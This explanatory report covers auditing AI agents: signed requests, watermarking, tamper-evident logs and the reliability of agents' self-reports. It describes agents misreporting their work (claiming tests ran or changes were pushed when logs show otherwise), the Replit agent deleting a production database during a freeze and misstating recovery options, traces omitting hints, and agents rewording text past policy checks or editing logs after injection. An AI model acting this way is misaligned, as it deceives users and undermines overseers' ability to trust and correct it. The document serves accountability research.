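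The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, makes actions harder to trace. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent that logs in to an MCP server gains access to every tool on it. A tool call contains no verifiable link to the consent or policy decision that justified it, and the records are scattered across individual tools' logs.

Pointers between logs, like those in the delegation field of Bindschaedler and colleagues' format, can partly fix this. In the email example, the assistant would send its entry's identifier along with the task. The sub-agent would store that identifier and return one of its own. An investigator could then follow the chain from either end, and a pointer to an entry that doesn't exist would reveal a gap.

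South and colleagues propose a fuller exchange, in which the second agent replies to a request with its interpretation of the limits, such as read-only access to two named columns of a table. The user or the first agent approves this interpretation and logs it. After the work, the second agent returns a receipt listing what it did and which resources it used.

This is useful when the two agents belong to different companies, because each company has its own record of what they agreed. But the receipt comes from the agent whose conduct may be in question, so an investigator would want to compare it with the database service's log. A pointer also doesn't give access to the entry it refers to, so if the skill's publisher refuses to open its records, the company can show only where the chain leads.

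### Signed web requests

Many agents act on websites that have no arrangement with the agents' operators. Sites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their IP address and User-Agent string, a line of text that a browser or bot sends to identify itself. Anyone can copy the string, and many unrelated customers of a cloud platform may share an IP address.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, replaces these clues with a signature. The operator publishes a public key at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and attaches the web address, an identifier for the key, and the signature's creation and expiry times. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and logs the web address as the agent's identity. It can store the key for later visits.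 If the operator changes its key, the address stays the same, so the site still recognises the agent.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

A signature can also meet the standard while covering only the website's name and the agent's key address, not the page or the content. Until the signature expires, anyone who observed the request could attach it to a different request to the same site. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. A signature covers the content only if the agent adds a fingerprint of it, which is optional. If the agent sent the disputed email through a webmail site with a minimal signature, the site could link the operator's key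 to a request but not to the text of the message.

A request can have several signatures, and one signature can cover another. This preserves evidence that both signers contributed, but the draft states that it doesn't express delegation or consent. The signer may also not be the party an investigator is looking for. For example, end users direct the "signed agents" defined in Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, but the hosting platform signs the agents' requests, so the signature identifies the platform rather than the user.

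### How agents identify themselves in practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of public documentation for 30 prominent agents, found that most gave outsiders little help identifying them. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven had stable, published User-Agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could check. Six used strings resembling those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

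The figure of 21 is based on public documentation, so some of those agents may disclose what they are even though their developers have not said so. Developers of business products generally leave disclosure to the company that deploys the agent.

Some developers also dispute that an agent should have to identify itself the way a bot does. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant and so needn't follow the rules websites set for crawlers. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

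The Index covers agents available by the end of 2025, and the technical standards have advanced since. The signature scheme became a working-group document at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and its current draft dates from September 2026. In October, Cloudflare announced in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) continuous checks on whether bots with a verified identity respect websites' preferences, on the grounds that identity alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

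In November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) discussed the people behind the agents. A website visited by a personal agent, such as Meta's Muse or OpenAI's dots, can often identify the agent but not its user. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare's customers can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one abusive account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. A site would presumably still need the operator's help to find out whose account it is. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take the issue of delegation to standards bodies, but did not name its members. These steps make identification easier for operators that want it, but they don't show how many of the Index's 30 agents now sign their requests.

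### Inferring authorship when the logs are missing

Sometimes no complete log is available, for example when someone has pasted an agent's text into a report or when several companies each have only part of the record. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which marks the text so that an auditor can infer which agent wrote each passage.

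A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities. Under this method, each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts those probabilities in a pattern specific to that agent. Readers don't notice the shifts, which did not significantly change a small model's accuracy on two sets of maths problems.

An auditor who holds a register of all the keys can look for the patterns. Each token *j* gets a score *x*ⱼ(*a*) for how well it fits the key of agent *a*. Single tokens are unreliable, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of *w* tokens starting at position *t*:

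*f*(*t*, *a*) = [*x*ₜ(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊𝑤₋₁(*a*)] / *w*

The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch. A sudden change in its lead over the runner-up suggests that another agent has taken over.

The researchers tested groups of four, five and six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The new watermarking method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models given only the text got no more than about a third right. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, did nearly as well as the new one. It beat the better of them by 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the group, so most of the benefit comes from marking the text at all.

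In a second experiment, closer to an investigation, the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and asked which agent was responsible for the failure. Three procedures for identifying that agent were right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the marks, and in 0% to 4.2% without them. The marks therefore recovered useful information, but the answer was still wrong more than three times out of four. Even with the names intact, the same procedures were right only 33% to 54% of the time, so knowing which agent wrote each passage is not enough to reliably identify whose mistake caused the failure.

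The method also works only if every agent applies its key while writing. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the marks, and the researchers did not test the method against people who deliberately remove or forge them. In the email example, the method might show that the sub-agent wrote the sentence containing the phone number, although one sentence is little text to measure. It would not show which component fetched the number.

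Text marks are a poor fit for actions because, as *TRACE* (2026) explains, they are largely lost when software converts a model's output into a tool call. Newer methods instead hide an identifier in the agent's pattern of choices, such as which of several suitable actions it takes. But many steps allow only one sensible action, and pushing the agent towards another would harm its work. An intermediary that resells access to an agent can also edit the logs in which an auditor would look for the pattern. *TRACE* proposes marks designed to survive such editing. *Is This Your Agent?* (October 2026) still describes the reliability of these marks under changing conditions as an open question.

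### From causing harm to answering for it

If the company reconstructed the whole chain, it would find several causes of the disclosure. The employee asked for the email, the assistant delegated the drafting, the skill made too broad a query, the database service returned the phone number, the policy check missed it and the employee approved the result. If any one of these steps had gone differently, the number might have stayed private. The chain doesn't show which cause matters most, and deciding who should answer for the harm requires rules from outside the log.

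Moral blame usually depends on what people knew and could control. The employee's approval was the last step before the email went out, but if the approval screen showed only a one-line summary, she had little chance of noticing the number. Whoever designed the screen may deserve more of the blame, but the delegation chain doesn't include them because they took no part in the run.

Legal responsibility can also fall on someone who neither did the act nor authorised it. South and colleagues discuss the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a business can be bound by what its representative does if an outsider would reasonably believe that the representative had permission. They argue that signed delegation would reduce the need for this doctrine, because outsiders could check the permission directly. They are also uncertain how courts will adapt such rules to AI agents.

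South and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its website chatbot had given a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its own digital infrastructure. By that reasoning, the company in the email example could not escape responsibility by proving that its sub-agent wrote the sentence. The proof would matter more in a dispute between the company and its suppliers.

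Such disputes may be hard to resolve. Staufer and colleagues describe agents made with business platforms as joint products in which the platform can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect the model's behaviour. A contract might settle which of them pays. But the customer whose phone number the email disclosed is not a party to that contract, and would first need to know which company to ask.

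## Making changes to the record detectable

In the email example, the company that disclosed the phone number also keeps the log that would prove it. An auditor who reads that log a month later needs to know whether anyone has changed it. The company may want to hide a mistake, and an intruder may want to remove evidence of a break-in. An agent with shell access to the machine that stores the log could also edit it, for example if hidden instructions on a web page told it to.

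Cryptography can't stop someone from deleting a log file. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, explains that preventing deletion takes write-once hardware, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. The paper is one of the origins of the methods described here, and a journal version appeared in 1999 as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*. One of its examples is an electronic wallet that keeps a log for a bank but is held by a customer who might want to cheat.

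Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident, meaning that someone who checks it later can detect changes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) includes this property in its definition of an audit trail.

### Four attacks on a log

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over the agent's machine and can do four things to the log:

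- **Edit an entry.** If the employee approved a one-line summary, the company could replace it in the log with the full text of the email.
- **Delete an entry.** The company could remove the blocked first draft.
- **Reorder entries.** If the employee approved the email only after the agent had sent it, the company could move the approval up.
- **Show different histories to different people.** The regulator could receive a log that includes the blocked draft, and the customer's lawyer a log without it. Each would look consistent on its own.

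### Hashes, chains and signatures

Tamper-evident logs rely on hashes, short fingerprints that can show whether a copy of a text is genuine. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash for a text of any length. The same text always produces the same hash, changing one comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

The software must write each entry in exactly one way before hashing it, because the same fields in a different order would produce a different hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore use an encoding with strict rules for the order of fields and the format of numbers.

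A hash chain protects the sequence of entries as well. Each entry stores the hash of the one before it:

prevᵢ = *H*(eᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry number *i* and *H* is the hash function. Suppose the log has five entries: the database query, the blocked draft, the second draft, the approval and the sending. Entry 3 contains the hash of entry 2, the blocked draft. If someone edits entry 2, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 3. Deleting it or swapping it with another entry also causes a mismatch. Entry 5 is less well protected because no later entry contains its hash.

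A more serious weakness is that anyone who can write to the whole log can edit entry 2, put its new hash in entry 3, and update the remaining hashes in the same way to produce a valid chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' tool calls, acknowledges that a complete rewrite of the system's log can be detected only by comparing it with a hash stored elsewhere.

Schneier and Kelsey defended against such rewriting with a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine shares a starting key, A₀, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry *j*, it uses the current key Aⱼ to compute an authentication code for the chain so far. It then derives the next key and erases the old one:

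Aⱼ₊₁ = *H*("Increment Hash", Aⱼ)

An intruder who breaks in after entry 1,000 finds only key 1,001. Hash functions can't be run backwards, so the intruder can't recover the earlier keys or produce valid codes for altered entries. The trusted machine can recompute every key from A₀ and find the changes. But this method doesn't protect against a company that controls the logging software from the start, because it could keep copies of the old keys.

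A digital signature lets outsiders check the log without sharing a secret with the company. Each hash in the chain depends on all the entries before it, so the company can cover the whole log by signing only the latest hash. An intruder without the private key can't sign a rewritten version. The company could still rewrite the log and sign it again, but if someone else already has the earlier signed hash, the company can't plausibly deny having signed it.

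Nian and colleagues use these techniques to define their four levels of integrity strength. Level 0 has no protection. At level 1 the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography links them. Level 2 adds a hash chain and level 3 adds signatures. Only two of the approaches they compared had any cryptographic or tamper-evident protection. Their own program, Aegis, reaches level 3, and the short delay it adds to each tool call includes the time for signing and chaining.

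The scale doesn't account for who holds the signing key. A company that signs its own log reaches the top level even if it could rewrite the log and sign it again. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, points out that checking a signed and chained log authenticates the entries supplied but can't rule out a rewritten chain unless an outside party holds an earlier hash.

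### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

Checking one entry against a hash chain can require processing many others. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain. Their prototype, which used a Merkle tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

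A Merkle tree combines the hashes of log entries in pairs until only one, the root, is left, so a change to any entry changes the root. For a log of eight entries, the software first hashes each entry to get h₁ to h₈. It then joins h₁ and h₂ end to end and hashes the result to get h₁₂, and does the same for the other pairs. It combines the four resulting hashes in the same way to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, then combines those two to get the root.

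Suppose an auditor already has the root and wants proof that the log contains entry 3. The company provides the entry and three other hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor then computes, with ‖ meaning "joined to":

1. h₃ = *H*(e₃)
2. h₃₄ = *H*(h₃ ‖ h₄)
3. h₁₂₃₄ = *H*(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)
4. root = *H*(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

If the result matches the root the auditor already has, entry 3 was in the log when the company computed that root. A forged entry would give a different result, and finding other hashes that would still produce the same root would be computationally infeasible. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries, which may concern other customers.

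Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Three hashes are enough for eight entries because 2³ = 8. A batch of 100 entries needs seven, since 2⁶ is 64 and 2⁷ is 128. At 32 bytes each, seven hashes take 224 bytes.

Real systems need a few more rules. Bindschaedler and colleagues repeat the last entry's hash when the number of entries isn't a power of two. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) put one byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without this, an attacker might be able to present a pair of hashes as an entry.

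### Giving the root to outsiders

The proof is useful only if the auditor got the root before the company had a reason to change the log. A company that supplies the root during the audit could have built a new tree the night before. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore divide the log into batches, compute a Merkle root Mₜ for each batch *t*, and link it to the previous batch:

Rₜ = *H*(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

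For the first batch, 32 zero bytes take the place of the previous root. The company then publishes each Rₜ in a place where the company can't change it, a step called anchoring. No log content leaves the company. If the company later deletes a whole batch, the next published root will link to a batch the company can't produce.

Anchoring commits the company to its record before it knows which entries will matter. In the email example, the complaint arrived the day after the agent sent the message. If the company had published a root the evening before the complaint, it could not then have removed the blocked draft unnoticed. It could still rewrite anything recorded since the last published root, so publishing more often leaves less of the record open to undetected changes. A company might also delay publishing when something has gone wrong, so someone outside the company has to watch for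 late publications.

A similar system has existed for years for the security certificates that certificate authorities issue to vouch for websites' identities. Certificate Transparency records these certificates in public logs so that website owners can spot any they didn't request. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now protects billions of certificates and proposes using such logs for agents' actions.

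Certificate Transparency logs also provide consistency proofs, which show that a longer log still begins with the same entries as a shorter one. Suppose a log has four entries and its root is *k*. After it grows to seven entries, its new root is *H*(*k* ‖ *l*), where *l* is the combined hash of the three new entries. Someone who kept *k* needs only *l* to check that the first four entries are unchanged. Other sizes need slightly longer proofs, such as four hashes to go from three entries to seven.

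A dishonest log operator could still maintain two trees and show them to different people, with valid proofs for each. Laurie and colleagues concede that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach suggest that people who receive signed roots pass them on to auditors, who compare them and ask the log operator to prove that the roots are consistent. At least one auditor has to be honest, and tampering goes undetected if nobody checks. In the email example, the regulator and the customer's lawyer would discover the two histories if they compared roots. Publishing every root in one place that both can read has the same effect.

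### How well the layers work together

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers in their Agent Flight Recorder. They simulated a log of 10,000 events and carried out each of the four attacks at ten positions, including the last two entries. The table shows how often their verification program detected the attack.

| Attack | Plain log | With a hash chain | With Merkle batches added | With published roots added |
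|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Different histories | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The program raised no false alarms. With the chain alone, it missed edits and deletions only at the final entry, because no later entry stores its hash. The 90% detection rate therefore means that the program caught changes at nine positions out of ten, not that one edit in ten would escape detection in practice. With Merkle batches, it also caught changes to the final entry, because the software had stored that entry's hash when it sealed the batch. Divergent histories passed every check until the researchers compared them with published roots.

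The first two layers would do worse against a capable attacker. The simulated edits broke the stored hashes, but someone with full control of the machine could recompute the chain and the batch roots to match the edits. Only a copy held elsewhere would then reveal the change, so the last column matters most to an auditor who suspects the company itself.

Recording an event with the full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. The plain log took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the added structure and protection roughly doubled both. Sealing a batch and signing its root took about 30 milliseconds once every 100 events. These delays are negligible for an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond.

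Publishing one root for every 100 events would take 1,000 publications for 100,000 events. The researchers project that these would cost $2.30 in total on a low-cost blockchain built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation required in 100 transactions on a test network, then assumed a fee level and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency, so the real cost would vary with both.

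Smaller batches cost more but leave less time for rewriting. For an agent that performs one action per second, a batch of 10 leaves 10 seconds and costs $22.95, while a batch of 1,000 leaves about 17 minutes and costs 23 cents. Many agents are much slower. If the email agent takes only 20 relevant actions each morning, a batch of 100 takes five mornings to fill, and the company could rewrite the log throughout that time. Such an agent should publish on a schedule instead. At the projected fee, publishing every hour would cost about $20 a year.

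The main limitation of these tests is their synthetic workloads. The researchers generated events using eight kinds of tool, with frequencies estimated from public documentation. They also replayed five real runs of a programming agent, 38 events in total, but only to check the recording overhead. They didn't build or test any of the alternatives to a blockchain.

### Choosing an outside party

Each method of protecting or anchoring a log requires trusting someone. The table draws on Bindschaedler and colleagues' comparison and adds write-once storage, which they discuss separately.

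| Method | Whom people have to trust | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever administers the storage | Internal audits |
| Signed digests (signed hashes of the log, issued at intervals) | The holder of the signing key | Disputes in which the signer has no stake |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | A company and its auditor have agreed on a log |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | A company and its auditor have agreed on an authority |
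| Public blockchain | No single operator, but the network has to keep running and preserve its records | The parties have not agreed on an intermediary |

If the company only wants to know whether its own engineers have altered the log, a hash chain on write-once storage is enough, provided those engineers don't administer the storage. It won't convince the customer because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, an append-only log within the operator's own domain can provide evidence of tampering but still requires people to trust the operator.

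A cloud provider can issue signed digests, as Amazon does for its cloud customers' activity logs. These are useful when two customers disagree, but not when a customer is in dispute with Amazon.

A timestamping authority receives a hash of the log, but not the log itself, and returns a signed statement of when the hash arrived. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for an open-source agent recorder, in which an outside witness periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. If the company deletes a day's entries and recomputes the chain, the log will no longer match the witness's figures. Customers can rely on this check only if the company doesn't run the witness.

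Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain is the only one of these options that needs no prior agreement on whom to trust. This helps when agents from two companies work together and the companies later blame each other. But outsiders still have to know which blockchain address belongs to the company's recorder, and the company has to hand over the entry and its proof. If it loses the entry, the root proves only that a log existed.

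For the disputed email, a timestamp from an independent authority would probably be enough. The customer would have to trust the authority not to collude with the company, but that takes much less trust than relying on the company's own log.

### Missing and false entries

All these methods protect entries only after the software has written them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a hash chain revealed none of 28 falsified records. The researchers modified the scaffold of aider, a programming agent, to omit the model's reply in 14 runs and to add a sentence the model never wrote in another 14.

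Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software with one model, yet the saved records looked complete.

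*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that sealing a log can't show that the log is complete. The proof compares two possible versions of March. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The company's signed log is the same in both versions, and so is any hash of it that an outsider holds. An auditor who has only the log and the hash can't tell which version is true, so they can't justify concluding that every email had approval.

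In the paper's worked example, a company supplies a signed, chained log of three emails with attachments, and every check succeeds, but the mail gateway's own record shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't yet say whether the agent broke the rule, but knows from the second record that the log is missing an email and what evidence would help explain why, such as which program connected to the gateway.

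Dai and colleagues tested this approach by keeping a separate ledger of the messages between scaffold and model, then checking the scaffold's record against it for omissions and additions. On runs with a model they hadn't used before, and with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. The ledger was part of the researchers' own test environment. In a real dispute, someone independent of the company would have to keep it.

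Such ledgers seem to be rare. The same researchers examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other 13 had nothing comparable. The researchers used a language model to classify the frameworks from their source code, and a second vendor's model also identified none with such a record.

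Schneier and Kelsey point out that an attacker who controls the logging machine can make it write anything. Only entries from before the break-in can remain trustworthy. If the company itself is dishonest, the log may never have been trustworthy, and anchoring only stops the company from changing its account afterwards.

### What attested hardware would add

A company can falsify new entries by changing the software that writes them. Attested hardware is meant to reveal such changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program even from the machine's operating system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones already use such areas for fingerprint and face recognition.

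The hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key certified by the manufacturer. This process, called remote attestation, lets an auditor compare the signed hash with the hash of a published version. If the company had altered its recorder to skip blocked drafts, the hashes would differ.

The auditor also has to know that a particular log entry came from the attested machine. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, links the entry to the machine by putting a hash of the action's recorded outcome into the signed statement, along with a random number chosen by the auditor. In a small test, the verification program accepted a genuine statement and detected a changed model fingerprint, a reused statement, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine statement.

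The test shows that the procedure works, but not that real hardware would be secure. Sokolov used a software imitation of a security chip, an invented agent record and a stand-in for the model's fingerprint. A real system would have to measure the model itself, which not all deployments do. Even then, an auditor often couldn't confirm the result by running the model again, because models can give different answers to the same input.

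Attestation also moves trust to the chip manufacturer and to whoever checks the signed statements. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence depends on how well the protected area is built and whether the list of approved software is up to date. A deployer that runs agents on its own machines has complete physical access to them, and Crosby and Wallach warned that trusted hardware has to withstand an attacker with that access.

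Attestation would make it harder to alter the recorder secretly, but a badly designed recorder would still leave things out. Even if an auditor had confirmed that SWE-agent was running exactly as released, its records would still have lacked the rejected tool calls.

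## The agent's own account as evidence

A complete, well-protected log of the disputed email would show that the policy check blocked the first draft and passed the second, but not why the agent reworded the text. The agent might have been trying to remove the private data, or trying different phrasings until one got past the check. To find out why an agent acted, investigators usually turn to text the model wrote: the plan it stated beforehand, the reasoning trace it produced while working, and the self-report it gave at the end.

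### How a model produces its account

A model writes the agent's account of its actions one token at a time, like any other output, and no step in that process checks the account against the activity log.

An agent may write its plan in prose or in a task list that the scaffold provides. It often does so before it has read most of the files involved, and the scaffold doesn't require it to follow the original steps.

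A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an action or answer. Writing out intermediate steps improves models' results on many problems, so developers train models to do it at length. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained one such model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers and the right format, regardless of what the trace contained. This kind of training favours traces that lead to correct answers, whether or not they describe how the model reached those answers.

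A model writes its self-report from whatever is left in its prompt. If the scaffold has replaced earlier steps with a shorter list, as Codex does in long conversations, the model may be describing actions it can no longer look up. It may also be repeating another agent's claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Opus 5 model can pass on claims from sub-agents without verifying them. In the email example, the assistant could tell the employee that the draft contained no private data only because the sub-agent had said so.

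### What reports leave out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) contains the largest comparison of these texts with activity logs. It uses SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects with programming agents. About 83% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code, and the full collection contains 355,942 tool calls.

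The researchers treated the agent's final message in each session as its self-report. They used a language model to split the reports, and the plans written in prose, into single statements, and took more planned steps directly from the agents' task lists. This gave them 45,206 planned steps and 20,641 claims. To compare these with the logs, they sorted planned steps, tool calls and claims into six types: reading, writing, running commands, using the network, managing tasks or sub-agents, and everything else.

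They also matched individual claims to log entries. If a claim named a file or command, a program linked it to the first entry containing that name. A language model judged most of the claims that this rule couldn't place, about half of the total.

In the 5,115 sessions with both a report and a log, the reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers acknowledge that a report has to be shorter than a log. Their measure also matches each claim to only one action, so four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions, even if one claim is that the agent updated a dozen files. The low average shows how condensed the reports are, which doesn't necessarily make them misleading.

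In a second test, the researchers gave a language model only the report and had it list the types of action the report implied. They scored each list with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when the list includes wrong items or omits real ones. The mean score was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log. Brevity also explains much of this result, since a list of four correct actions from a session of 59 would score only 0.13. Even a correct item gives little detail, since it might show that the agent ran a command but not which one.

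The share of actions left out of reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in sessions where the work went well, so a user can't treat a sparse report as a sign that something went wrong.

### When the agent departs from its plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. They treated the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* as sequences of action types. LCS is the length of the longest series of items that appears in the same order in two sequences, though not necessarily side by side. The researchers calculated how far the agent departed from its plan, and whether its report was closer to the plan or the log:

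divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

The vertical bars mean the number of items in a sequence. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads, edits, reads again and edits again, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log in order, so divergence is 1/3. Both reported steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive repair score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

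Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair score was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports were closer to the log when agents followed their plans, and closer to the abandoned plan when agents departed furthest from it.

Part of this relationship comes from the formulas. If every planned step appears in the log in order, the log also contains anything the report shares with the plan, so repair can't be above zero. The highest possible repair score rises as divergence grows. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences and 95% of the effect remained, but that adjustment doesn't remove the built-in link. The drift may be real, but the correlation probably overstates it. The study also doesn't show that agents intended to hide anything.

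### Claims with nothing behind them

The individual cases are easier to interpret. The researchers compared a sample of claims with the logs by hand, and these are some of the results.

| Claim in the report | What the log contained | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Twelve actions, in which every command was a text search of the test files. No command ran the tests. | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a status check, but no command to upload the changes | No |
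| "Created PR #117." (a request to merge code) | Eleven calls inspecting an automated build, then file reads, but no command to create the request | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | The merge, three edits, the commit and the upload | Yes |

A user who read only the first report would assume the tests had run. Checking the log would be enough to show that they hadn't.

Checking such claims automatically proved difficult. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich coded 99 claims by hand, and the language model's verdicts matched theirs on 56%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.185. The model rated 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% in the hand coding. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, and they think the true share is probably higher. The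 9.4% figure also relies partly on this model, but its leniency would have made the reports look more complete than they were.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked reports from the same collection for false claims by hand. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the work, and another verified the labels. Of these reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. The absence of a test did not by itself count against a report.

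A separate analysis covered 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated how successful the work had been. In one case, a user reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and assured the user that they would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because every database instruction began with a comment and the agent's code discarded any instruction that did.

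The log of that session would show a real edit, so the log alone wouldn't contradict the agent's report. Supporting a claim about an outcome takes a second log entry, for the action that tested it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software for reviewing agents' work could flag outcome claims that have no such entry.

Software can do better than the lenient model when its instructions are more specific. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the earlier record, guided by the kinds of error they had found. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 percentage points lower when the researchers only asked it to find unfaithful claims. Both methods could search the record of the work, so a company that kept only the reports could not use either.

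### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his production database during a freeze on code changes, as SFist (2025) and other outlets reported. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version of a project, could not recover the data. Lemkin discovered the error by recovering the data. He described both the advice and the successful rollback in a post of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces. The Stack quoted a description of the function stating that it covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or been unaware of the recovery options.

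Analytics India Magazine repeated the agent's error. Drawing on Lemkin's screenshots of the agent's statements, it reported that the operation could not be reversed and that the AI's "own logs" had confirmed this. An activity log could have shown which command deleted the data, but whether the data could be restored depended on Replit's backups, and the agent's statement was not evidence about those.

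Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as admitting, when pressed, that it "panicked" and made a catastrophic error of judgement. This is weak evidence of what led the model to run the command, because the model wrote it after the deletion, in a conversation with a user who was accusing it of wrongdoing. The allegation that the agent had also fabricated reports and user data comes from Lemkin.

### Do reasoning traces show what drove an answer?

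A model writes its reasoning trace before it acts, so the trace may be better evidence of why it acted than an explanation written afterwards. Researchers test this by changing something that should affect the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it. In early experiments from 2023, hints or biased examples influenced models' answers, but the models gave other reasons for them. Those models lacked the training in long reasoning that current models receive.

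Newer reasoning models do better but still omit much. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a similar design. The experimenters added to each question a sentence in which the user tentatively suggested the correct answer. They kept cases in which the model was wrong without the suggestion and right with it, discarding only three because the trace referred to the suggestion. Anyone reading the remaining traces would think the model had worked out the answer alone. The paper concludes that automatic measures of unfaithful reasoning fail where models are wrong, which is where an investigator would most need them.

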